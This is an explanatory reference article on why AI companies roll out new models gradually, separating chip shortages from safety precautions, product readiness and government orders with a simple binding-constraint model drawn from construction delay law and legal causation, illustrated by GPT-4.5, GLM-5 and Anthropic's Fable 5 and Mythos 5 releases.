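# Telling compute shortages from safety precautions in gradual AI releases

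## How a new AI capability reaches users

Companies that develop large AI models often give a new capability to a few users first and to everyone else weeks or months later. Voice conversation, video generation and computer use (where a model operates a computer's mouse and keyboard) all arrived this way. A *gradual rollout* is a launch in which access widens in steps, whatever the cause. The cause may be a shortage of computing power, a safety precaution, an unfinished product, a government's demand, or a combination, and these can look much the same from outside the company.

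On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5, because it lacked some of the protections against misuse. Fable 5 had those protections, and businesses paying by use could access it immediately. Anthropic announced that subscribers would get two weeks of use at no extra cost, then have to pay separately until it could restore the model to their plans, "when sufficient capacity allows". The limit on Mythos 5 was thus a safety precaution, while the one on subscribers' use of Fable 5 was due to limited capacity. Three days later a US export control directive led the company to suspend both versions. Anthropic had given reasons for both of its own restrictions, but many launches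 come with less explanation, and the reason a company gives may not be the one that determined its decision.

### From trained model to mass use

Training produces a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how it responds, but not a product the public can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Building the system takes additional time, so a model can be ready well before its product is.

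The first users are the developer's own staff. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this internal stage at weeks or months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. The known figure for GPT-5 is the three weeks that the outside evaluator METR had it before launch, and OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a developer may never release a model outside the company.

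Next, outsiders get access, some to look for dangers and others, as customers, to find out how good the model is. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes evaluators who often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. Before the June launch, Anthropic gave access for both purposes. The UK's AI Security Institute tried to break Fable 5's protections in a brief testing window, and the payments company Stripe used the model on Stripe's own code. Someone who knew only that a few outsiders had early access could not tell which purpose it served.

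After that the developer may run a small preview, often with a waitlist. It may also restrict the preview to *vetted access*, which limits use to people whom the developer or a government has approved, by identity or purpose. Wider access usually comes through an app subscription, with tiers at different prices, and through the *API*, the interface that programmers and businesses use to build on a model, usually paying per unit of text processed. A model reaches *general availability* when any customer who accepts the terms and pays the price can use it. Around the launch the developer normally publishes a *system card*, a document that reports the model's capabilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it.

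The order of these steps varies, and the last one may never happen. Fable 5 was available on the API before it was a settled part of any subscription. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* shows that people on the free plan still could not use any Fable model in early December 2026.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out the standard six levels of release, from most closed to most open. At the first level, people outside the developer cannot use the system and may not know it exists. The second is gradual or staged release. The third is hosted access, where the developer runs the model on its own servers and people use it through a web page or an app. The fourth is access through an API. The fifth is downloadable weights, which people can run on their own machines, and the sixth is a fully open system, with every component public, including the training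 data. Each step towards openness makes outside research easier and misuse harder to control. At the middle levels, the developer can either gate access, admitting only selected people, or open it to the public.

Solaiman uses "gradual" and "staged" interchangeably, and treats the time between stages as time to reduce risk by monitoring for malicious use and researching harms, as when OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. That definition excludes a launch that widens slowly because the company is short of chips. It is clearer to use *staged release* only for a gradual rollout whose steps are meant to limit harm and allow testing and protective work between them, and to use "gradual" whatever the cause.

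The other feature is who controls the machines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still uses Solaiman's gradient but pairs it with structured access, in which a developer offers a capability only through an interface it controls. The developer can then enforce rules, watch for abuse and withdraw access, which it cannot do once users can download the weights. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted model, but the weights leaked within 12 days, which defeated the purpose of the planned stages. However, hosted and API access require the developer's own chips to do the work for every user it admits.

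### What running a model consumes

Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference, and a developer's *inference capacity* is the computing power it has for this, as opposed to training new models. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, notes that the total cost of running a model can match or exceed the cost of training it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that one copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone may download, needs at least 8 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a compressed form and 12 at full precision with the longest inputs. The chips alone cost $200,000 to $300,000. They argue that releasing a model does not by itself make it accessible. A developer that hosts its own model faces the same costs, multiplied by the number of copies it must run.

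How many users can share a copy? Erdil's simplest case, a model on a single chip handling short texts, shows where the limit comes from. A model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. For each token, the chip must read all the weights from memory and then do about two arithmetic operations per weight for every request it is serving. Chips overlap the two jobs, so the slower one sets the time:

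time per token = max( pN / B , 2Nb / C )

Here N is the number of weights, p is the bytes per weight, B is the bytes the chip can read per second, C is the operations it can do per second, and b is the batch size, the number of requests it serves at once. Dividing by b gives the chip time each user's token takes.

A chip similar to an H100 can read about 3 trillion bytes and perform about 1,000 trillion operations per second. If it runs a small model with 8 billion weights at 2 bytes each, generating one token for each user takes 5.3 milliseconds to read the weights, regardless of the number of users, and 0.016 milliseconds of arithmetic per user. The chip can therefore serve 333 users as fast as one, at 1/333 of the cost per token, which is why providers batch requests. Beyond 333, each additional request slows everyone down without lowering the cost per token. The provider then needs another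 chip. If it has none, it must accept slower answers, make people queue, cap their use or turn them away.

Larger models run on many chips that have to exchange data, which creates a trade-off between speed and cost. In a simplified version of his model, Erdil finds that adding chips speeds up the output to a certain point and then slows it down. At the fastest setup, each token uses about three times as much chip time as at the cheapest one. Customers can see this trade-off in prices. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a mode that writes up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price per token.

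The load also depends on what users do, so the number of users is a poor guide to how much capacity a launch requires. Bengio and colleagues explain that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, need more computing at the time of use. Long inputs take up memory. Solaiman and colleagues put the working memory for a maximum-length input to Llama 3.1 405B at 123 gigabytes, more than one H100 holds.

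API users pay in proportion to what they consume, while subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, a coding job that reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $25 on the API. Subscribers may also use a model through *usage credits*, which are prepaid and metered on top of the subscription. Metered prices restrain demand on their own, but a flat-rate plan needs a usage limit to do so. A developer short of chips therefore has good reason to keep the API open and restrict subscribers first. A developer with plenty of chips also has good reason to do this if it loses money on heavy subscribers, so the pattern is weaker evidence of a shortage than it seems.

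### Four causes that can look alike

A *capacity-driven rollout* would go faster if the developer had more inference capacity. In a staged release, the developer holds back access until it has tested the model or built *safeguards*. These are measures that reduce misuse or accidents, such as training the model to refuse, classifiers that block requests, and monitoring. *Product readiness* is whether a feature is reliable, fast and good enough to ship, apart from safety and capacity. A government may also order or request a delay, and a country's laws may require one or leave the developer unsure whether it can launch there.

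Each of these can produce a waitlist, a small test group and slow widening.

| Cause | Why there is a waitlist | Why the test group is small | Why access widens slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | More people want access than the chips can serve | A few users reveal how much computing each one needs | New chips arrive, or engineers make the model cheaper to run |
| Safety | Staff check who applicants are and what they want | Testers look for misuse and for ways round the safeguards | Each step needs test results or better safeguards |
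| Product readiness | The team admits only as many users as it can support | Early users find faults | Engineers fix faults before the next group joins |
| Government or law | Users need official approval, or their country's rules are unsettled | Only approved organisations or countries may take part | Approvals come one at a time |

These four are not the only possibilities. Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may grow reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because releasing them would help competitors. A company with this motive could cite any cause in the table.

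Several causes can also delay a release at once, but they seldom matter equally. The *binding constraint* is the one that currently sets the pace, so easing it alone would widen access. A *slack constraint* is real but does not currently set the pace. If safety tests will take three more weeks and the chips will not arrive for ten, the tests are slack, because finishing them tomorrow would not give anyone access sooner. The company could still truthfully say that it was testing for safety, so its *stated reason*, the cause it gives in public, can be true without being the binding constraint.

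### Late launch, narrow access and low limits

People who complain that they cannot get a new model may mean that it came out late, that few people have access to it, or that each user can use it only a little. These problems can have different causes.

How late a launch is depends on whether the delay is counted from the end of training, the first internal use, the announcement or a promised release date. Companies seldom publish the first two dates. The six weeks for Mythos Preview are known because Anthropic gave the date of first internal use in its system card. Even when that date is known, a long internal stage does not prove that anyone was holding the model back, since the developer may still have been finishing it.

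Narrow access restricts who may use a model, as with Mythos 5, while low limits restrict how much each user can use it. In December 2026, subscribers on Anthropic's more expensive plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable models, while those on the standard paid plan had to buy usage credits to use them. A company can impose one restriction without the other, so approved users of a restricted model may have ample use of it, while users of a model open to every paying customer may reach their limits early in the week.

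Low usage limits often indicate a shortage of chips, and narrow access often indicates caution, but neither inference is reliable. Solaiman counts limits on the rate of requests among the safety controls that an API makes possible, and a company with few chips may admit few people and give them generous limits. Distinguishing limits from access still helps prevent an explanation of one restriction from being mistaken for an explanation of another. Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed Fable 5's phased launch to unexpectedly high demand. That explained what subscribers got, but not why a hospital or a bank needed approval to use Mythos 5.

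### Why the cause matters

Much of AI safety policy still rests on companies' promises. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Many of these frameworks are built on if-then commitments, in which a company promises to add specified protections or hold a model back if the model turns out to have some dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and note that there are still few outside checks on the frameworks. A launch delayed by a chip shortage can look like a kept promise, but it doesn't show that the company would hold back a model it had the chips to release.

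The reason for a gradual release also affects how soon a capability will spread. A shortage of capacity eases as data centres open and models become cheaper to run, so a forecaster can look at construction schedules and prices. A safety restriction lasts until the developer trusts its safeguards or changes its mind about the danger, and a forecaster can learn little about that timing from chip deliveries. A shortage can ease while a safety restriction on the same model remains. By November 2026, Anthropic had cut the price of its newest Fable and Mythos models to a fifth below June's, but organisations still had to apply for Mythos.

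The remedy for a slow rollout depends on its cause. More electricity and chips would speed up a rollout limited by computing capacity, but they would not help if the model lacks adequate safeguards. In that case, more time and better access for outside testers might help. A government that misreads the cause could subsidise data centres when its own approval process is causing the delay. It could also mistake a chip shortage for caution and fail to expect a wider release once the company gets more chips. Policymakers will find it hard to avoid such mistakes because, as Bengio and colleagues report, they have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their models.

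## How several requirements set the pace of one rollout

A simple model helps identify the binding constraint when several requirements are holding up the same rollout. The model is this reference's own, not an established method.

### The launch date and the number of users

Suppose a developer will launch only when it has met four requirements: safety, capacity for the first users, a working product, and legal or government clearance. Call the dates on which it meets them t_S, t_C, t_P and t_G. The launch date T is the latest of the four:

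T = max(t_S, t_C, t_P, t_G)

After launch, each requirement allows a certain number of users, and the developer can admit only as many as the lowest limit:

N = min(n_S, n_C, n_P, n_G)

The two formulas express the same idea, because a requirement's limit is zero until the developer meets it. The launch date is therefore the first day on which the smallest limit is above zero. If fewer than N people want the product, none of the four requirements limits access.

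The numbers in this example are invented. Three million people want to use a new video generator.

| Requirement | Date met | Users allowed, 10–16 June | Users allowed from 17 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 10 June | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Capacity | 20 May | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Product | 10 May | 50,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Law | 1 May | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| **Result** | **Launch on 10 June** | **50,000 users** | **400,000 users** |

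The safety team finishes last, so its work determines the launch date. In the first week, the engineers admit only 50,000 people in case they missed faults in the product, although the chips could serve eight times as many. From 17 June, chip capacity limits how many people can get in. Someone who joined the waitlist in late May and got in at the end of the year would have waited first for the safety team, then because of the engineers' cap, and then for chips, and the waitlist page might have looked the same throughout.

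Easing one constraint helps only until another becomes the limit. Even if new chips in September could serve 2.5 million people, the developer would admit only 2 million, because the rules in some countries remain unsettled.

Builders have long planned this way. The Society of Construction Law's *Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017), a British guide to disputes over late buildings, defines the critical path as the longest sequence of tasks, which determines how long the whole project takes. A task's "float", or slack, is how long it can slip without delaying completion. In the example, safety has no slack, capacity has 21 days, the product has 31 and the law has 40. Chips arriving two weeks late would not have delayed the launch, but chips arriving four weeks late would have moved it to 17 June and made capacity the binding constraint. Aceris Law's *Construction Delays and Arbitration* (2026)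 warns against judging a delay by the original plan, since a task that once had slack can become critical during a project.

The formulas apply to one group of users at a time. A preview for 200 approved customers needs few chips, and the developer may accept weaker safeguards because its staff can watch all 200 accounts. The preview therefore has its own four dates, and the requirement that delays it may differ from the one that later delays the public launch.

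### What counts as the cause

The test for a binding constraint also defines *the cause* of a past delay or limit, which is the requirement that would have widened access if it alone had been eased. By this definition, safety caused the June launch date in the example. If the testers had finished a week earlier, the product would have launched on 3 June, but finishing five weeks earlier would have moved the launch only to 20 May, because the chips were not available before then. Easing the latest requirement can gain at most the gap between it and the second latest, which is 21 days here. Easing any of the other three alone gains nothing.

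Economists ask a similar question about slow-growing countries, using a method called growth diagnostics, and courts ask it about injuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the standard legal version, called the but-for test. Under this test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act.

The answer depends on what needs explaining. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) discusses a forest that would have burned in May without heavy rain in April, and burned in June instead. It would be odd to say that the rain caused the fire, but sensible to say that it caused the fire to happen in June rather than May. In the same way, safety testing caused the video generator to launch on 10 June rather than 20 May, but it did not cause the launch itself.

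"Easing" a requirement also needs a precise meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a defendant who destroys a ship's life preserver before a sailor drowns. To apply the but-for test, a court must imagine the voyage without that act, and it could imagine many versions, including one in which heavy seas destroy the life preserver anyway. Likewise, a rollout could have avoided its safety delay because the company hired more testers, dropped the tests, or found on the first day that the model was harmless. The most useful comparison keeps the safety standard fixed and supposes that the company met it sooner. Otherwise a company that delays for safety would always count as delaying by choice, since it could have launched without testing.

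### When two requirements are late together

If the chips in the example had also arrived on 10 June, finishing the tests a week earlier or getting the chips a week earlier would not alone have moved the launch, because the other requirement would still have been unmet. By the but-for test, neither requirement caused the delay. Yet something did delay the launch, since the product was ready on 10 May and the public waited another month.

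Philosophers and lawyers call this overdetermination. Aceris Law illustrates it with a building site where the owner failed to get an excavation permit and the contractor failed to bring an excavator. Either failure alone would have stopped the digging for the same ten days. In the classic legal case, two fires join and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Courts reject the conclusion that neither fire was a cause.

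The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that avoids this result. Under the NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"), a condition is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to bring about the effect, even if another set was also enough. The unfinished tests and the company's rule against launching an untested model were together enough to prevent a launch before 10 June. The unfinished tests were a necessary part of that set, because the rule would not prevent a launch once testing was complete. The missing chips were a necessary part of another sufficient set, so both requirements caused the delay. Fumerton and Kress (2001) reported in *Causation and the Law* that most scholars considered Wright's analysis an improvement on the classic account by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. According to Wright (2021), *Identifying and Assigning Liability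 Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, academics generally accepted the test, as did a growing number of the courts that knew of it.

For rollouts, the NESS test works best when applied to each day separately. In the original example, the chips were ready on 20 May and the tests were finished on 10 June. On 15 May the missing chips and the unfinished tests were each enough to prevent a launch, so both caused that day's wait. On 1 June only the tests were still unfinished. Safety and capacity therefore both caused the first ten of the 31 days between the finished product and the launch, and safety alone caused the other 21.

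Construction lawyers disagree about what caused the delay on days like those first ten. In the Society of Construction Law's worked example, a contractor's mistake will delay a building from 21 January to 25 February. A few weeks after the mistake, the owner orders a change that alone would have delayed it from 1 to 14 February. On one view, both are causes for that fortnight, since either alone would have delayed the building. On the other, only the contractor's mistake is a cause, because the owner's change did not make the building any later than it was already going to be. The Society recommends the second view, which recent lower-court decisions in England have consistently taken. That view also works better for launch dates, at least for a reader who wants to know what would have brought the product out sooner. The day-by-day count is still useful because it shows how close capacity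 came to being the binding constraint.

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, approach overdetermination differently. They use equations to describe how each fact depends on others, then ask whether the effect would depend on the suspected cause if some circumstances were changed. In the tied case, if the chips had arrived on 20 May, the date of the tests would have made a difference, so the tests count as a cause. The same reasoning makes the chips a cause. A further condition rules out changes that would disturb the process that actually produced the effect, because without it almost anything could count as a cause.

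Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, tightened the rule so that the other facts may be held only at their real values. With the chips fixed at 10 June, faster testing changes nothing, so the tests alone are no longer a cause. Instead, the two late requirements together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern's example is a forest fire with two possible sources, lightning (L) and a dropped match (M), where 1 means that something happened and 0 that it did not. The fire equals min(L, M) if the forest burns only when both occur, and max(L, M) if either is enough. Halpern grants that the older definition arguably has the advantage of calling each source a cause in the second case, while the newer one distinguishes the two cases.

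A launch needs every requirement to be met, so a single unmet requirement is enough to delay it. Chips and safety tests both make nearly any launch possible, so saying that they did doesn't explain why people had to wait.

Halpern's newer definition fits decisions about a tied rollout well. Adding only chips or only testers would not have helped, but adding both could have brought the launch forward to 10 May, when the product was ready. Two requirements are *jointly binding* when access widens only if both are eased.

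### What "both" can mean

People often answer "both" when asked whether safety or capacity held a product back, as some commentators did about Claude Mythos Preview. That answer can describe different situations.

| Situation | In the invented example | Would more chips alone have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The two requirements are jointly binding | Tests finish and chips arrive on 10 June | No |
| One binds first and the other later | Tests set the launch date, and chips limit users from 17 June | Not before launch, but yes from 17 June |
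| Both are unmet, but one is slack | On 15 May chips and tests are both missing, and the tests will take longer | No |

Only the top row is a tie, and ties are uncommon. The Society of Construction Law expects true concurrent delay, in which two independent delays occur and take effect at the same time, to be rare. English judges use a looser standard. CMS's *Law and regulation of concurrent delay in England* quotes a 2018 Court of Appeal decision that requires two or more effective causes "of approximately equal causative potency". That standard is hard to apply to a launch date, because a requirement met three weeks before the last one has no effect on the date, however much work it took.

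AACE International's *Forensic Schedule Analysis* (2011), a guide from a cost engineers' association, describes two schools of thought on how close two dates must be to count as a tie. Under one, delays are concurrent only if they happen at the same time, usually measured to the day. Under the other, they need only fall within the same period of analysis, usually a month, which produces many more ties. The Society of Construction Law advises allowing a margin for error, since delay analysis is rarely accurate to within a few days. An outsider studying an AI launch may need a margin of weeks. If nobody outside can tell whether the chips or the tests were ready last, the right conclusion is that the cause is unknown, not that both caused the delay.

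Describing a tied delay as "60% safety and 40% capacity" also means little. In the model, dividing a delay into days has a factual basis, but for days on which either requirement alone would have caused the delay, assigning percentages is a judgement about fairness. Scottish courts divide responsibility for concurrent delays by how strongly each cause contributed and how blameworthy each party was, which according to Aceris Law leaves the decision-maker considerable discretion.

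### Requirements that affect one another

In practice, the four dates are not independent, although the analysis so far has treated them that way. In the simplest case, the requirements form a chain. If a government agency starts its two-week review only after it receives the safety results, the launch date is t_S plus two weeks. Speeding up either the testing or the review alone would bring the launch forward, so both pass the but-for test. This is therefore a stronger sense of "both" than any in the table.

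Safeguards can reduce capacity because classifiers that screen requests and answers need computing power of their own. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a way to estimate the cost for one such system. The method multiplies the tokens each classifier reads and writes by Anthropic's API prices for models of that size, then compares the total with the price of running the model the classifiers protect. If the classifiers on the video generator add 25% to the computing needed per user, chips that could serve 400,000 people without them can serve only 320,000. The company could admit more people with either more chips or classifiers that needed less computing, so it could truthfully attribute the limit to a chip shortage or to its safeguards.

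This effect has become much smaller. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a production system that runs a lightweight check on every exchange and uses a separate classifier as a second stage. Its computing overhead is 3.5% of the previous generation's. If the invented 25% extra load fell in the same proportion, it would be under 1%, and the same chips could serve about 397,000 people. Classifiers that add so little load could hardly explain a waitlist of millions. The system also refused only 0.05% of real queries, which matters for product readiness because users get annoyed when a filter blocks harmless requests.

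Testing needs chips as well. Evaluators may run a model many thousands of times, and the chips they use cannot serve customers in the meantime. A test programme planned for 30 days may take closer to 60 if the company can spare only half the planned chips. The company can then say truthfully that safety testing delayed the launch, although more chips would have shortened the delay.

A developer can also reduce its need for chips by making a smaller or compressed version of the model. If the new version needs half the computing power, the limit in the example rises from 400,000 users to 800,000. But the earlier test results may not hold for the new version. If the testers need three more weeks, the launch moves from 10 June to 1 July. With the same cautious first week after either launch, the company can serve up to 400,000 users from 17 June or up to 800,000 from 8 July. Someone who saw only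 the July launch would see the safety tests, but might never learn that the company was testing a new version because it was short of chips.

Planning can make two requirements appear to delay a rollout equally when only one is responsible. Suppose the safety team could finish by 10 June but learns in April that the chips will not come until 15 July. It has little reason to hurry, so it moves staff to other work and schedules its tests to end on 15 July too. AACE International calls this pacing, which means deliberately slowing one task because another is already late. Its example is a landscaping crew that leaves a site and returns later because work inside the building has fallen behind. In a related case, a contractor puts up steel late because the equipment it will support is late, and AACE International treats the two delays as one.

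The but-for test still works here if it accounts for the team's plans. Had the company known in April that the chips would arrive on 10 June, the testers would have kept to their original schedule and the launch would have come five weeks earlier, so capacity caused the delay. But if the chips had arrived on 10 June without warning, the tests would still have been unfinished and the launch would not have gone ahead that day. The result therefore depends on when the team learns of the change. Two people can agree on every date and still disagree about the cause if one treats the testing schedule as fixed and the other treats it as a response to the chip delivery. Halpern and Pearl accept that verdicts depend on the model, and they see this as an advantage because people can then argue about which model describes the world better.

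A company can also pace its chip bookings to its safety tests. If it expects the tests to end in July, it has no reason to pay for idle chips in June, so it may book them for July and appear to have a shortage. AACE International suggests three checks for a claim of pacing. The other delay must have come first, and the team must have been able to return to its normal speed. A record made at the time showing that the team slowed down on purpose strengthens the claim. Such records are very rare even in construction, where millions in damages can depend on them. An AI company has less reason to write one, and outsiders are unlikely to see any that it writes.

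## Rollouts limited by computing capacity

A developer that runs short of chips can usually still serve some people. It estimates how many and chooses which ones. The estimate can be wrong, and the choice reflects the developer's priorities, so a chip shortage rarely fully explains who had to wait.

### From a demand forecast to a ration

Developers often have to pay for chips before they know how many people will want a new feature. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), buying too many erodes profit, while buying too few leaves customers unserved and likely to go elsewhere. Developers have to plan for peak demand because users expect answers right away.

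A rough estimate of the chips needed at that moment is:

chips = U × a × r / c

U is the number of people with access, a is the share of them using the feature at the peak, r is the output each active session takes per second, and c is the output one chip produces per second. The table applies this to the invented video generator from the previous section, which 3 million people wanted, and to a text chat feature with the same number of users. All the numbers are illustrative.

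| | Text chat | Video generator |
|---|---|---|
| People with access (U) | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Share active at the peak (a) | 1% | 1% |
| Output per session per second (r) | 30 tokens | 0.05 seconds of video |
| Output per chip per second (c) | 3,000 tokens | 0.05 seconds of video |
| **Chips needed** | **300** | **30,000** |

In the video column, each active user requests a 10-second clip every 200 seconds, and a chip takes 200 seconds to make one. Each active user therefore occupies a whole chip, while one chip can generate text for 100 chat users at once.

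A developer that already has K chips can turn the formula round to find how many people it can admit:

U = K × c / (a × r)

With 4,000 chips, it could serve 40 million chat users but only 400,000 video users. The formula is crude because it ignores the computing needed to process users' input, which matters a great deal for coding tools that take in far more text than they produce.

The least certain term before a launch is usually a, the share of users active at the peak. If it is 3% instead of 1%, the 4,000 chips can support only 133,000 users. A cautious developer may therefore start with a small group, measure its usage, and admit more people once it trusts the measurements. If the share is only 0.5%, the developer can double the number of users with the same chips. Outsiders would then see access widen without any new hardware.

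When forecast demand exceeds supply, the developer has to ration compute, and each method changes a different part of the formula. Waitlists and launches limited to one subscription tier or region reduce U. Quotas reduce the time people spend using the feature, which lowers the share active at once. Quotas can also be tightened only at peak hours, as Anthropic did for individual subscribers to Claude Code, its coding tool, until May 2026. Higher prices discourage both joining and heavy use and, unlike waitlists, bring in more money per chip.

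Regional limits are harder to interpret. Anthropic says that customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need computing capacity in their own region to meet legal requirements. A hospital in one country may therefore have to wait while chips in another go unused, and both the law and the local chip shortage would cause the delay.

### GPT-4.5 and GLM-5

OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5, a very large model, is an unusually clear example. Subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan got access at launch on 27 February 2025, but those on the $20 Plus plan had to wait. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had wanted to launch on both plans together but was "out of GPUs", the graphics chips that run most AI models. He said tens of thousands more would arrive the following week and that Plus subscribers would then get the model. They began to get it on 5 March.

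Altman had said what caused the delay, how OpenAI would fix it and when, and the wait ended roughly on schedule. GPT-4.5's high price also fits a shortage of computing capacity. On the API, it cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. Safety is a poor explanation for the week's delay, because paying developers could use GPT-4.5 through the API from the first day.

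Zhipu, a Beijing developer known abroad as Z.ai, also cited limited computing capacity when it released its model GLM-5 in February 2026. It told subscribers to its coding plan that it would roll the model out gradually for that reason, starting with the most expensive tier. Zhipu had also published the model's weights, so anyone with enough hardware could run GLM-5 without Zhipu's permission. A company that feared misuse would be unlikely to have done that, so the limit on the hosted version was almost certainly not a safety precaution. US export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, so the US government may have contributed to Zhipu's shortage.

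### What else the chips could do

In February 2025, OpenAI was using its chips to run ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of people and to train new models. When Altman said the company was out of chips, he meant that all of them were already in use, and that OpenAI was unwilling to interrupt this work to give Plus subscribers GPT-4.5 a week sooner.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, explains the economics in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. A factory that spends $10 on materials for each widget will keep making widgets as long as they sell for more than $10, which is the marginal cost, or the cost of making one more. AI chips are different because their electricity costs little compared with the chips themselves, so their owner will run them all the time. To serve one more customer, the owner gives up whatever else those chips could have done, which economists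 call the opportunity cost.

Thompson's main evidence is Microsoft, whose cloud business, Azure, grew less than investors expected in a quarter when demand exceeded supply. On the earnings call, Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said Microsoft allocates chips first to its own Copilot products, which are AI assistants for office work and programming, then to research and product development, with the remainder going to Azure's customers. She said Azure would have grown by more than 40 percent if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, explained that Microsoft's own products have higher profit margins and bring in more revenue from each customer over time.

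Hood had a reason to present a disappointing number as the result of a choice, so the 40 figure deserves some caution. The order of priority she described is more credible because it was unwelcome news for Azure's customers. A business that could not rent chips from Microsoft that winter faced a real shortage, but Microsoft had chosen to let that shortage fall on Azure's customers.

The same decision can affect AI developers that rent from the big cloud companies. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI products. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic warns investors in its IPO prospectus that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs".

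A rough calculation shows why subscribers are often the ones who wait. Suppose a chip generates 500 tokens per second, or 1.8 million an hour. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, an hour of API work would bring in $90. A subscriber who pays $100 a month and uses 10 million tokens pays $10 per million, so the same hour would bring in $18. Serving that subscriber costs the developer $72 an hour in forgone revenue if API customers are waiting, but brings in an extra $18 if none are. Whether there is "capacity" for subscribers therefore depends partly on how busy the API is.

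A rollout like this is still limited by computing capacity, because more chips would speed it up. But changing the company's priorities would too, and a company that blames a shortage mentions only the chips. Thompson also used this argument to suggest a commercial motive for the limits on Claude Mythos Preview.

### The SpaceX deal

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and would have access to it within the month. The same day, it doubled the amount that subscribers could use Claude Code in any five-hour period, ended the peak-hour reductions for its Pro and Max plans, and considerably raised the rate at which API customers could use its Opus models.

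This is the clearest recent evidence that computing capacity was limiting use. When Anthropic raised the limits, it directly attributed the increase to this and other recent computing deals, and it announced no new model or safety result at the same time.

However, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted a SpaceX filing showing that the capacity was to build up over May and June. Anthropic therefore raised the limits before it had most of the new chips. It had probably been keeping some capacity in reserve, or was willing to run its existing chips closer to their limit for a few weeks because it knew more were coming. Either way, part of the earlier restriction came from Anthropic's choice to keep spare capacity.

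According to the filing, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for the chips until May 2029, after a lower initial rate, though either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The full rate comes to $3.75 billion a quarter. By comparison, Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on all its computing in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $11.6 billion. SpaceX also had to decide how to allocate its computing capacity. It rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic even though it develops a rival model, Grok, and was training the next version at a neighbouring site.

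### Fable 5's subscription windows

Five weeks later Anthropic rationed access again, this time by giving subscribers Fable 5 free for only two weeks. Most gradual rollouts start with a few users and add more, but Anthropic let in every paying subscriber at once and planned to move them all to usage credits afterwards. It expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict", and two weeks of ordinary use would have let it measure that demand.

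The same day, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (Constellation Research, 2026) interpreted the plan as a sign of limited capacity. It also noted that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable Claude model. Fear of misuse would not explain the plan, since anyone could buy the same model through the API.

The schedule lasted less than a week. A government order cut off everyone's access to the model on 12 June, and after access returned on 1 July, Anthropic changed the end date three times.

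| Dates in 2026 | What subscribers could do with Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Use it on any paid plan, with credits due to start on 23 June |
| 12–30 June | Nothing, because of the government order |
| 1–7 July | Use it on their plans again, with credits due to start on 8 July |
| 8–12 July | Keep using it, after a first extension |
| 13–19 July | Keep using it, after a second extension |
| From 20 July | On Max and Team Premium, spend up to half of their weekly limit on it; on Pro and Team Standard, buy credits |

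Anthropic twice extended Fable 5's free period for subscribers, first to 12 July and then to 19 July, although the move to credits had looked certain on 7 July. That day, Mehta (2026) reported in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* that subscribers would lose the model at midnight. An Anthropic engineer, Thariq Shihipar, had written that it would return to standard plans when "capacity allows", but gave no date. Mehta noted that Anthropic had cut the free period from two weeks to one and inferred that the return might be some way off. At the second extension, the technology site Noqta reported that Anthropic still planned to charge for credits from 20 July, at the API price.

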